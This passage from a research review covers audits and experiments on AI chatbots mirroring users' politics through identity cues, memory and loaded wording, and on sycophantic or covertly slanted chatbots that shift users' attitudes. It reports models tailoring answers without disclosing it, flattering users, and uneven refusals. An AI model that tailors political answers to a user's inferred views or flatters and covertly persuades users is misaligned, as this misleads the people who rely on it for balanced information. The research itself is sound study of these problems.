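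The two cues together moved the models about as far as the stronger cue alone. When the cues conflicted, the models sometimes followed the user's identity rather than the stated opinion. Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B both moved right by nearly 7 points when told that a user belonged to a group called Committed Conservatives and shown that user's left-leaning opinion. It is odd for a model to set aside what a person has just written in favour of what similar people usually think. However, these two figures are rough, because the judges agreed less well on answers to combined cues.

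Bias that follows from an identity cue is also harder to spot. The judges flagged answers that treated only one side as defensible, and answers that left out one side's facts.

| Share of answers flagged | No cue | Identity only | Opinion only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One side as the only defensible one | 18% | 30% | 38% | 49% |
| One side's facts missing | 9% | 20% | 28% | 39% |

Fu and colleagues also told the models not to mention the user's persona or social category, so the answers contained no hint of the cue. Users who have expressed no opinion have little reason to suspect that an answer reflects assumptions about their views.

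### One model in two audits

Timoneda also tested whether assistants guess a user's views on one topic from their views on another. After the abortion questions, the invented user asked whether people should have free access to guns, which had not come up before. Only Grok's answers varied with the user's views on abortion. This seems to contradict Fu and colleagues, who found that every model they tested used a user's identity to guess opinions the user had not given.

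The choice of models explains some of the disagreement, but two models appear in both audits. One of them, Gemma 4, refused every question about guns in Timoneda's conversations, whatever the user's politics, but its answers shifted with the user's identity in the other experiment. The tasks were very different, since Fu and colleagues gave each model a user's background and instructed it to provide an opinion on a news item for that user, while Timoneda's user just asked questions. An instruction to give an opinion removes the option of refusing, and air-quality rules may also trigger fewer safeguards than guns do.

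The two results therefore apply to different everyday uses of a chatbot. Timoneda's conversations are closer to asking a chatbot for its view of a notorious controversy. Asking for a commentary on a news story, or help with a speech, is closer to the experiment by Fu and colleagues, and users who do this may get more mirroring.

### Loaded words and labelled users

Both audits keep the final question the same for every user. But real partisans choose their own words, which can reveal their politics even to an assistant with no memory. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, measured this with a set of test questions called POLI-SHIFT. They tested ten models on ten disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, and scored stance on a five-point scale.

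The first test swapped contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", in questions about the same policy. On average, the models' answers moved 0.74 points towards the side that uses the term in the question. The swap reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for three closed models. The closed-model figure was mostly due to GPT-6 Luna, which reversed itself in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%.

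Loaded premises had a larger effect, 1.14 points. For example, one version of a question about immigration might begin with pressure on public services, and the other with economic growth. This result is harder to interpret, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge. A model that agrees that immigration puts pressure on services may be accepting a factual claim without changing its position on policy.

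In the third test, the questions stayed fixed and the models received a short biography of the user. The biographies covered 2,700 combinations of political ideology, race, gender, age and education. Ideology had by far the largest effect, while the effects of the other four attributes were small and inconsistent. Answers for liberal and conservative users differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points for the open-weight models, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

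Refusals were a problem here too. Gemini gave usable ratings for only 59% of the biography prompts and failed more often with conservative users than with liberal ones, so Macmillan-Scott and colleagues left it out of this analysis. Excluding it made sense for measuring stance, but the uneven failures are also a difference in how Gemini treats liberal and conservative users.

Question format also changed the results. Contested terms had more influence in multiple-choice questions for nine of the ten models, while premises had more influence in open answers for eight of them. The biographies appeared only with multiple-choice questions, so it's unclear from this test whether longer answers would show more mirroring or less.

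### Profiles with no politics in them

A profile without any politics may not be harmless, even if age, gender and education barely change an assistant's political stance. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models with such profiles, which covered demographics, intelligence and personality. An AI judge compared each personalized answer with a generic one.

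The effect depended on the model's role. When users asked for personal advice, models given a user profile more often challenged the user's framing of the problem. The judge found the personalized answer more accepting of that framing in only 27% of comparisons. When a model had to defend a position in a debate, a profile made it more open to the user's side in 70% of comparisons. Kelley and Riedl suggest that a model acting as an adviser uses personal details to diagnose the problem, while one acting as a peer uses them to avoid conflict.

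The researchers then tested parts of the profile separately, using one model, Qwen3 235B, and users who disagreed with it. An irrelevant text of a similar kind had no effect, and the judge chose each answer half the time. Demographic details alone made the personalized answer more open in 83.5% of comparisons, compared with 84.5% for a full profile written in the first person. Personality and intelligence therefore added little.

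This audit and POLI-SHIFT, where demographics hardly mattered, measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. An assistant can show openness to a user's argument in a courteous opening sentence without changing its stance. A choice between two answers also records only how often one is more open, so a trivial difference that appears every time would score 100%.

Another experiment supports the idea that tone changes more easily than position. Over ten rounds of debate, a profile alone did not significantly increase how often the model abandoned its position. The model did so more often only when the opponent's arguments drew on invented personal experience, which also gave the model something new to respond to.

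Political conversations can involve both roles. Anna is asking for advice when she wants to know how the tariffs will affect her household budget, and she is debating once she tells the assistant its answer is wrong. Kelley and Riedl did not test whether the pattern carries over to politics, but if it does, her profile would matter more after she starts arguing.

### Memory

Most of these audits place the information about the user in the prompt. In a product, this information often comes from memory, and getting it into memory can be hard. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, created ChatGPT accounts for an invented Republican and an invented Democrat when the product ran on GPT-4o, a model since retired. The accounts included no party affiliation, but each was supposed to acquire views on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes.

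ChatGPT stored nothing when the researchers stated those views ten times in a row, so they had to discuss the views with it at length. It saved the Democrat's support for abortion rights after eight messages. After 20 messages, it still had not saved the Republican's opposition to diversity programmes because it kept supplying counterarguments, so the researchers told it to remember that view. They also gave the same views to a third account as custom instructions.

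They then asked eight questions on other subjects. When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT proposed finishing border barriers and setting term limits for Congress with the Republican's custom instructions, and electoral reform and clean energy with the Democrat's. The contrast was milder when ChatGPT used memory. Both accounts got answers that mentioned education, but the Republican's stressed national history and shared values, while the Democrat's stressed poorly served areas and media literacy. The answers about the effects of climate change were much the same.

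These answers are suggestive, but Karadal and Keküllüoğlu asked most questions only once per condition and did not measure how much answers vary when the question and settings stay the same. They scored how many words the answers shared on a scale from 0 to 1. When the user's politics were stored in memory, the Republican's and Democrat's answers scored 0.24 on average. The Republican's answers from memory and from custom instructions scored 0.23. By this crude measure, two answers for the same Republican were no more alike than answers for opposing partisans.

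Hagar (2026) dealt with the noise directly in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, using TRACE, software that runs a model with tools and memories the researcher controls. Six recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 midterm elections, ten times under each condition. For a given question, every model received the same ten search results: three articles each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one that promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. The conditions differed only in a one-sentence memory about the user. The placebo memory, that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk, had no detectable effect.

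Hagar scored the first three sources in each answer from −1 (all left-leaning) to +1 (all right-leaning). The memory "The user identifies as a Republican" moved the score right by 0.125, roughly as if one answer in five had swapped a left-leaning source for a right-leaning one. The Democratic memory moved it left by only 0.035, which was not statistically significant. Without any memory, the sources already leaned left in all six models, so by this measure, tailoring answers to the Republican moved the sources closer to an even split on average, and closer than the Democrat's.

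Memories about occupation had no significant effect. Hagar chose professors and real estate brokers because professors are heavily Democratic and brokers heavily Republican, but the models either didn't infer politics from occupation or didn't act on the inference. If the same holds for tariffs, Ben's machine shop would affect the choice of sources less than the note about Republican events.

A stated preference for a publisher had by far the largest effect, raising the chance that the publisher appeared among the first three sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. When the memory said that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election, sources moved to the right about as much as they did with the Republican memory. This memory also increased citations of the misleading articles. Claude Opus 5.5 cited them in 54% of its answers with the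 memory and 24% without it, though citing an article doesn't necessarily mean endorsing it. The three OpenAI models never cited them.

TRACE fixed the search results, so it measures only how a model chooses among sources it has already found. In ChatGPT, memory can also affect the search itself, which the experiment doesn't test.

Users can't easily switch such effects off by asking. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) studied conversations that hinted at a user's demographic group without naming it. They found an internal signal in five models that tracked changes in the models' recommendations. Removing the signal often worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics. The study covered recommendations and demographic groups, so its findings may not fully apply to politics, but they give reason to doubt that an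 instruction such as "don't tailor political answers to me" would be enough.

### How plainly the user speaks

Much of the variation between audits probably comes from how strongly each one signals the user's politics. In Timoneda's abortion conversations, GPT-5.5's averages for strong liberals and strong conservatives differed by 36% of the scale. In POLI-SHIFT, the gap for GPT-6 Luna was 17%. The models and tests were different, but Timoneda's users had already discussed abortion for several turns, while POLI-SHIFT introduced its users with a short biography.

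The profile's distance from the question also matters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that a profile placed directly before the question raised a model's rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. When a long conversation about science and mathematics came between the two, the increase was 2.4 points.

The audits also differ on which side gets more accommodation. Timoneda cites work by Törnberg and Schimmel in which systems accommodated conservatives more when the prompt stated the user's identity, and Hagar's results for sources were similar. But in the early replies of Timoneda's abortion conversations, most systems leaned more readily towards liberals. A left-leaning default might produce both patterns, because it leaves more room to move right, but a system that tends not to oppose abortion may stop near the middle.

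Real users seldom state their politics as plainly as the invented users in these audits. Every system in Timoneda's audit could place its users on a scale from conservative to liberal, but the models that Jain and colleagues tested had only students' ordinary queries to go on and often failed to work out the students' politics. An assistant can hardly mirror a view it hasn't detected, so the average effect among real users is likely to be smaller than these audits suggest.

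The design can also understate how much assistants adapt to a user's politics. Because every invented user asks identical questions, the tests leave out the loaded terms that partisans would use. Most tests also last a single turn, while a real user may return to a subject for months. Audits with invented users can't measure the net effect of these influences, so some researchers have turned to the accounts of real people.

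## Audits with real users: what memory does to political answers

From 31 October to 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, the Center for Information Technology Policy at Princeton sent political questions through the ChatGPT accounts of 160 real people. Any information ChatGPT had about their politics came from their own past conversations, and for some of them it may have had none. Unlike audits with invented users, this audit can therefore estimate how much mirroring occurs in actual use. As recently as April 2026, no study had directly tested how personalization influences the presentation of news, according to CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026).

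### Why each question went out four times

The participants lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. They first told the researchers their party, their ideology, their feelings about each party and how they planned to vote in the Senate race. The researchers did not share these answers with ChatGPT. Each participant then installed a browser extension that sent ChatGPT a set of questions and recorded the replies.

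Political scientists on the project chose the questions. Some were about candidates' positions ("Where do the Senate candidates in Ohio stand on corporate corruption?") or the administration's record, including the question about tariffs that Ben and Anna asked. Others were about local election news, such as a Trump rally in Port Huron. When asking for voting advice, users named a priority. For example, a Texan might say that the cost of living mattered most and ask whom to vote for.

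The extension sent every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off, because ChatGPT's answers vary even under the same settings. Suppose that without memory its answers to the tariff question are equally likely to score −1 or 0 for slant, where negative numbers favour Democrats. Two such answers will differ by half a point on average. This average difference between answers to the same question under the same settings is the noise floor. An auditor who compared one answer with memory and one without would expect a half-point difference even if memory had no effect, so only a difference above the noise floor can count as an effect of memory.

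If memory moves every answer one point to the right, so that the scores are 0 or +1, an answer with memory will differ from one without by one point on average. Subtracting the noise floor prevents false alarms, but here it leaves only half a point, which is half the true shift.

Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, scored the slant of each answer on a scale from −3 (most favourable to Democrats) to +3 (most favourable to Republicans). Each judge saw the four answers to a question together, in shuffled order and without labels showing which had used memory. A judge's midpoint may be off, but if it scores every answer half a point too far left, the difference between two answers stays the same.

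Participants read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part, such as personal details. This protected their privacy and probably helped keep the judges blind, since a mention of the user's job would reveal that an answer was personalized. It may also have removed some of the personalization that the audit was meant to measure.

### A tenth of a point

After subtracting the noise floor, the Princeton researchers found that answers with memory differed in slant from answers without it by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale (p < 0.001). This figure counts movement in any direction, including away from the user's party. The effect was largest for questions about news.

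The researchers measured mirroring separately. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own side on average, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker (p < 0.05). Subtracting the noise floor shrinks the 0.12 but not the 0.10, so their ratio is a poor measure of how much of memory's effect is mirroring.

The shift of 0.10 standard deviations gives a first estimate of *m*, the distance a real product moves its answers towards the user. If 0.12 standard deviations are about 0.1 points, *m* is a little over 0.08 points. Assuming the shift is similar for both parties, mirroring puts a Democrat's and a Republican's answers about 0.17 points apart, or 3% of the distance from −3 to +3. The equivalent gaps with invented users were 36% for GPT-5.5 and 17% for GPT-6 Luna. Those audits used other questions and models, but the difference is large enough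 to suggest that mirroring is much weaker when the assistant has to work out the user's politics from ordinary chats.

The estimate covers memory alone. Details that ChatGPT can see even with memory off, such as the user's name, affect all four answers, so any slant they cause cancels out. The audit also used set questions, whereas a real conversation can last an hour. In *AI Pandering* (2026), ChatGPT and Grok adapted to simulated partisans who hinted at their ideology over several turns. This adaptation could add to any effect of memory.

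The Princeton researchers call their analysis preliminary and warn that the numbers may change as they refine the methodology and data. The Center for Information Technology Policy republished the post on 18 November with the same results, while the fuller report was still in preparation.

### What a shift in emphasis looks like

The judges found that ChatGPT endorsed a candidate outright in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Memory was on for both, but two cases are too few to show that memory was the cause. If memory made no difference, both endorsements would still occur with memory on a quarter of the time.

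In one example, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer that scored 0 without memory. With memory, the answer scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. In another, a Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs got an answer that scored −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. By the judges' standard, memory made the Democrat's answer much less balanced and the Republican's more balanced. These examples are striking because the scores moved 30 and 15 times as far, respectively, as the average difference.

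The usual change is harder to see. The Princeton researchers found no substantial differences in ChatGPT's sources or tone, though answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. They attribute the slant to what the answers emphasize.

Emphasis alone can produce slant. Suppose two answers to the tariff question draw on the same four articles. Both mention that some factories have hired workers, that customs revenue has risen, that imported goods cost more and that farmers have lost export sales. The first opens with a paragraph on the factories and mentions the farmers in its last clause, while the second does the reverse. Software that counted sources, or positive and negative words, might find no difference, and a fact-checker would pass both. In voting advice, emphasis can also come from the choice of measure. If a user cares most about the cost of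 living, an answer can compare the candidates on petrol prices or on health insurance premiums, and that choice may determine which candidate looks better.

Hagar's experiment with controlled memories did find a change in sources, but his memory stated that the user was a Republican. Real memories are probably less blunt. CJR describes an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, collected when the product ran on GPT-4o. The system had created 96% of them without being explicitly told to, and 28% contained information that European privacy law treats as sensitive, a category that includes political opinions, health and religion. An entry about a church group or a union meeting hints at the user's politics, and that hint may be enough to change the order of an answer without changing its sources.

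### Students who rated their own answers

The Princeton audit used AI judges to measure slant, while Jain and colleagues asked the users themselves. After the 38 students had chatted with the study's chatbot for two weeks, two models each explained possible government policies on subjects such as abortion, immigration and taxes. For every topic, a model wrote one explanation with the student's whole conversation history in its input and one without it. The student saw both in random order and rated each from 1 (very dissimilar to my political views) to 4 (very similar). The students were politically mixed, with 17 liberals, 10 moderates and 11 conservatives.

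Having the history made no significant difference by itself. The estimates were +0.18 points for Claude Sonnet 4 (p = 0.44) and −0.04 for GPT 4.1 Mini (p = 0.78). But with so few students, a real effect of 0.18 could easily go undetected.

The result changed when Jain and colleagues accounted for how well each model had guessed the student's politics. The students had rated the guesses from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 for a model that declined to guess. Each additional point of accuracy went with explanations written with the history being closer to the student's views, by 0.20 points for Claude and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Compared with no guess, a very accurate guess went with explanations roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points closer on the four-point scale. Accuracy was not randomly assigned, so students whose politics are easy to guess may differ from the others in ways that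 also affect the ratings.

Students gave the two explanations different ratings in 48% of pairs. Without a second answer under each condition, we can't tell how much of that figure reflects personalization and how much reflects ordinary variation between answers. Some students saw a difference even when the model couldn't summarize their politics. Jain and colleagues suggest that models either become inconsistent when the input is long or tailor their answers without any relevant information. Repeated answers would have helped to distinguish these two possibilities.

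The political test used raw conversations, whereas products often use a condensed profile of the user. In a separate test on personal advice, the same researchers measured how often models failed to suggest that a user had done anything wrong when Reddit users had judged the person to be at fault. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this rate rose by 12 percentage points with raw conversations and by 45 with a memory profile. For Claude Sonnet 4, it rose by 2 and 33 points, respectively. A political test with profiles might therefore have found more mirroring, but GPT 5.1, the newest model in the advice test, showed no significant change with either. All these models date from 2025, so the study is better evidence that mirroring depends on correctly guessing the user's views than of how strong mirroring is today.

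### The product and the developer interface

Jain and colleagues had to build their own memory profiles because companies don't offer their products' memory features through the API, the interface that lets a program send text to a model and receive the reply. Researchers like APIs because they can run thousands of tests cheaply and control exactly what the model receives. ChatGPT's website and app use the same kind of model but add the company's hidden instructions, search tools, safety filters and the user's memory.

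In several audits with invented users, researchers write an invented memory into an API request. This shows how the model responds to that memory, but not what the product would store, when it would retrieve it or how it would phrase it. The test therefore misses any memory effect that depends on those steps.

Even without memory, the API and the chat product can give different results. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations in which a simulated user drifted into delusions or conspiracy theories. They used temporary chats, which carry nothing over from earlier conversations. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, through the API as in the chat product, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. With ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller and went the other way, so an auditor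 can't correct API results by a fixed amount.

The API results weren't stable either. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative as positive behaviour through the API, and by October the ratio had reversed under the same model name. None of these conversations tested political slant, but a political audit through the same API would face the same problem.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, found smaller differences on more conventional tests. They compared seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks, with memory off. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chat products, and two runs on the same question agreed 2.1 points more often. Adding published versions of the companies' hidden instructions, or changing the model's settings,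 didn't reliably close the gap. The lower agreement in the chat products suggests that auditors studying personalization can't use API runs to estimate how much a chat product's answers vary by chance.

Testing a model through the API can give a misleading picture of what app users see. Researchers at the design studio Convovo used the API to ask two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%. OpenAI objected that the test doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The Princeton audit supports that objection, since it found only 2 recommendations in 576 ChatGPT answers. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026)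 reports that the consumer apps also refused Convovo's question. However, Convovo's lead researcher later got the apps to name candidates with simple prompts, and their picks largely matched the API results. The API test therefore seems to have revealed a real leaning in the models that app users usually don't see.

Audits through real accounts also have drawbacks. Princeton's covers four days and one product, and nobody can rerun it with the same memories. MIT's LLM Election Observatory, described in *Q&A* (Abazorius, 2026), repeats a fixed set of questions every few days with different simulated locations and party affiliations. The Princeton researchers criticize such audits for ignoring how people really use chatbots, but the repetition lets the Observatory follow changes over a campaign, which a one-time audit of real accounts can't do.

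### Whether a shift this small matters

These differences may be too small to worry about. No reader would notice a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, and few are likely to change their vote because of the order of the paragraphs. People also get political information from television, friends and campaign advertisements, most of which are more slanted than ChatGPT's answers. Those answers might even be among the least slanted things a committed partisan reads in the week before an election.

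Small effects can add up over many people. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which about 42% of chatbot users said they used chatbots to search for information. Pew's figure of 8% for election information amounts to some 20 million people. But most of mirroring's effect on the vote would cancel out, because it pushes Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions and the two parties' supporters use chatbots at almost the same rate. A slant that is the same for everyone poses a greater risk of swinging an election. Mirroring could still move the two sides further apart, because that effect doesn't cancel.

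A better argument is that mirroring leans the same way on average however often the user asks, while random variation between answers averages out over a year of questions. How much this changes people's minds is unknown, though emphasis can clearly have some influence. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes an experiment with GPT-4o summaries of historical events that were all factually accurate and differed only in framing, tone and emphasis. The researchers had told the model to write some of the summaries with a liberal or conservative slant, so the differences were probably much larger than those memory produces.

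The average also hides differences between users. If ChatGPT could infer the politics of only half the Princeton participants and its answers to the rest didn't change, an overall shift of 0.10 standard deviations would mean a shift of 0.20 for those whose politics it inferred. A few large changes could also produce the same average, since one answer in thirty moving by three points is enough to produce 0.1. Steady small shifts and rare large ones need different remedies, and a company that checked only for explicit recommendations would miss most shifts of either kind. The average shift may grow as memory systems learn more about their users, or shrink if companies train models to ignore politics.

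For now, the shift looks too small to make ChatGPT seem neutral to both sides by itself. The news experiments suggest that partisans see a balanced report as about a third of a standard deviation more hostile than it is, which is several times the 0.10 shift that memory produces. The comparison is rough because the first figure is based on the spread of readers' ratings and the second on the spread of slant among ChatGPT's answers. A proper comparison would require readers to rate ChatGPT's answers.

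Neither study measured how neutral the answers seemed to participants. The students rated how close an explanation came to their own views, and a conservative could rate a text "very similar" because he thinks it is fair or because he likes its conservative slant. In the Princeton audit, participants read the answers only to decide what to hide. They had answers with and without memory in front of them, and their party was already recorded, so asking them which side each answer favoured would have shown whether memory made the answers seem more neutral.

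## Experiments on conversation: does an assistant that agrees seem unbiased?

None of the audits measured whether users thought an assistant was neutral. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people talk with chatbots that either agreed with them or challenged them, then asked how biased the chatbots seemed. Participants considered the agreeing chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. If the same is true of real products, an assistant that sides with each user could seem neutral to members of both political parties.

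### Orders to agree and orders to challenge

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the three experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to validate one group's views on gun control, and to question another group's views and open them up to other perspectives. A third group discussed gun control with GPT-4o without special instructions, and a control group chatted with it about owning dogs and cats. All participants rated how much they agreed with gun control, and how certain they were, before and after the conversation.

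The second experiment had 1,019 participants and switched the model to GPT-5 and the topics to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Each sample was fairly balanced between Democrats and Republicans, so the ratings don't just reflect one party's opinion of chatbots.

The conversations also changed people's attitudes a little. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that validating chatbots made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. GPT-4o without instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would.

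Accounts conflict on whether the challenging chatbots made attitudes less extreme. The paper's original abstract says they did, and Iyer puts the reduction at 2.28 points. Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise* says they did not, but that they made people enjoy the conversation less and reduced their desire to use the chatbot again. It is therefore doubtful whether a chatbot that argues back moderates anyone's attitudes. All three accounts report that validation makes attitudes more extreme.

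### What participants meant by "biased"

Participants were probably right to rate the challenging chatbots as biased. These chatbots had instructions to question whatever the participant believed, so a supporter of gun control heard mostly the case against it and an opponent heard mostly the case for it. By a standard such as equal space for each side's main arguments, the validating chatbots were also slanted, in the opposite direction, and participants were wrong to call them unbiased.

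The hostile media effect could explain part of this. It would make a chatbot that challenges Ben, the Republican machine-shop owner, seem more slanted than it is, and one that agrees with him seem less slanted than it is. But the agreeing chatbot would seem neutral only if his misperception were as large as its slant, which is hard to believe when the chatbot has been instructed to affirm everything he says.

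More likely, Ben knows the chatbot agrees with him and doesn't count that as bias. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants talked to chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them on a political issue, then said which the chatbot had mostly done. Most answered correctly, and they recognized agreement more reliably than disagreement. The paper suggests that a respectful tone made the disagreement less obvious. If people usually notice when a chatbot agrees with them, then "unbiased" can't simply mean that they saw no lean. A person who thinks gun control is plainly right may regard a chatbot that supports it as accurate rather than biased.

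A rating of bias therefore combines a judgement about the chatbot with a judgement about the issue. Rathje and colleagues' result still matters to companies, because users who regard agreement as accuracy won't complain about it. But the result doesn't show that users failed to see which way the chatbot leaned.

### One-sided facts and flattery

An agreeable chatbot can select facts that support the user's view, or it can praise the user for holding it. In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated these behaviors by having some of the validating and challenging chatbots provide facts and others only agree or disagree.

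When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to a validating one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to a challenging one. Iyer reports no difference when the chatbots gave no facts. Validation mainly affected enjoyment. People apparently liked the chatbot because it affirmed them, but changed their attitudes because of the facts it chose.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) separated the same two factors in a different way. Participants read about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of choosing one, and which many Americans know little about. The information favoured or opposed the system, in either a neutral or a highly flattering tone. Its slant strongly affected participants' attitudes, while flattery had a smaller effect of its own. Biased content had more influence on people who thought of machines as objective, but less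 on people who already trusted AI, which is surprising because one would expect trust to make people easier to persuade. Previous experience of ranked-choice voting made people less susceptible to both slant and flattery.

The slant in this experiment did not depend on the participant's own politics, so it was not mirroring. But both experiments suggest that selecting facts changes minds more than praise does, and selecting facts is closer to what memory does in ChatGPT. The Princeton researchers found that memory changed what answers emphasized but did not substantially change their tone. A user whose assistant mirrors him in this way may get the persuasive selection of facts without the praise, which he would enjoy but which could also alert him to the mirroring.

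It is unclear whether the validating chatbots seemed unbiased because of their friendly tone or their choice of facts. If tone was the reason, a small shift in emphasis would do little to make an assistant seem more balanced, and a company could make a balanced assistant seem fairer just by making it more courteous. Courtesy alone would not be enough if the reason was the choice of facts.

### Chatbots with a hidden party line

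The validating chatbots agreed openly, whereas Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied covert slant in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* and asked participants whether they had noticed it. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and gave each a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral. The model is now very old, but the design is still informative because the participants thought they were using an ordinary AI system.

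In one task, participants learned about obscure political topics by chatting with the model. Two of the topics usually appeal to conservatives, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to end), and two to liberals, such as multifamily housing. People used the model much like a search engine. About 81% of the opening messages just asked what the topic was, and only about 6% of participants asked for the model's opinion.

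The models' slant shifted participants' views. Democrats who used the conservative model became more favourable to conservative causes than Democrats who used the neutral one, and Republicans who used the liberal model became less favourable to conservative causes than Republicans who used the neutral one. A model slanted towards the participant's own party lowered support for the other side's causes but did not significantly raise support for the participant's own, perhaps because that support had little room to rise.

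In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing the remaining city funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and then revised it. Democrats who talked with the conservative model cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised that of veterans' services by 5.5 points. Republicans who talked with the liberal model raised education's share by an average of 5.0 points and cut that of public safety by 6.6 points.

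Fisher and colleagues then asked participants whether the model had been biased. Among those with a partisan model, 54% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes". That detection rate is only slightly above the 50% expected if people chose at random among the two yes and two no answers. It also isn't adjusted for the fact that some people would call even a neutral model biased.

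The figure combines participants whose model favoured their own party with participants whose model opposed it, so it can't show whether people overlook favourable slant in particular. For example, the average would be 54% if 74% of people noticed slant against their party and only 34% noticed slant towards it, but also if 54% noticed each. The relative hostile media effect predicts something like the first pattern, which would make mirroring hard to detect.

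Participants who noticed the bias did not move significantly less than those who missed it. A person can see that an adviser has an agenda and still learn from him. The evidence is weak, however. Only about 190 people used a partisan model, and Fisher and colleagues warn that the sample may have been too small to detect a protective effect. The experiment also did not randomly assign who noticed the bias. The slant may have been easiest to notice in the conversations where the model argued hardest, so awareness could have offered some protection that the stronger arguments cancelled out. Participants who said they knew more about AI than most people were less influenced in a few comparisons, but this too is only a correlation.

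GPT-4 sorted the budget conversations by persuasion technique, such as repetition or appeals to authority, and the partisan and neutral models did not differ significantly. They differed in framing, with the conservative model talking about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about equity and vulnerable residents. Memory has a similar but far weaker effect on ChatGPT's answers, so these models are a better guide to mirroring than chatbots that openly praise the user's views.

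### Advice about personal quarrels

Much of the research on agreeable assistants concerns private life, where there are no political parties and no hostile media effect in the usual sense. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people recall a real conflict, such as leaving someone out of a party, and discuss it with GPT-4o over eight turns. One version of the model treated the user's behaviour as reasonable and morally acceptable, while the other treated it as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Both had instructions to be polite and empathic.

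People who had talked to the approving version considered themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They trusted the approving version more, rated its responses higher and were more inclined to use it again.

Participants were no more likely to call the AI objective when its responses were approving. In the 2025 preprint of the study, Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to search participants' written reflections for remarks that the AI was objective, fair or unbiased. Such remarks appeared in 7% of reflections on approving responses and 8% of reflections on disapproving ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. One participant praised the AI's "helpful guidance free from bias".

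This seems to conflict with Rathje and colleagues' finding that people saw a large difference in bias between agreeing and challenging chatbots. One reason may be that Rathje's team asked everyone to rate bias, while Cheng and colleagues counted only people who mentioned it unprompted, and fewer than 10% did. The subject may also matter. People who ask about a quarrel often half expect to hear that they behaved badly, so criticism can seem honest, while a gun owner who hears the case for gun control is more likely to suspect a political motive.

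As in the political experiments, Cheng and colleagues compared two one-sided chatbots. They included no neutral version because they had found that people often interpreted neutral responses as approval. In the Beirut experiment, by contrast, viewers saw coverage as hostile when it didn't take their side. The difference fits the idea that people are less suspicious of a text that nobody else will read. But it may also arise because someone who has just described an embarrassing episode takes the absence of blame as support. If neutral political answers came across as friendly too, an assistant would not need to mirror its users to satisfy them.

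Flattery may influence people more when they see its source as objective. In a separate experiment, 801 people each read a single response to an imagined conflict, and approval had a larger effect on those who considered the adviser more objective. The direction of cause is uncertain, however, because people who are persuaded that they were right may then describe the adviser as objective.

### Warning people about flattery

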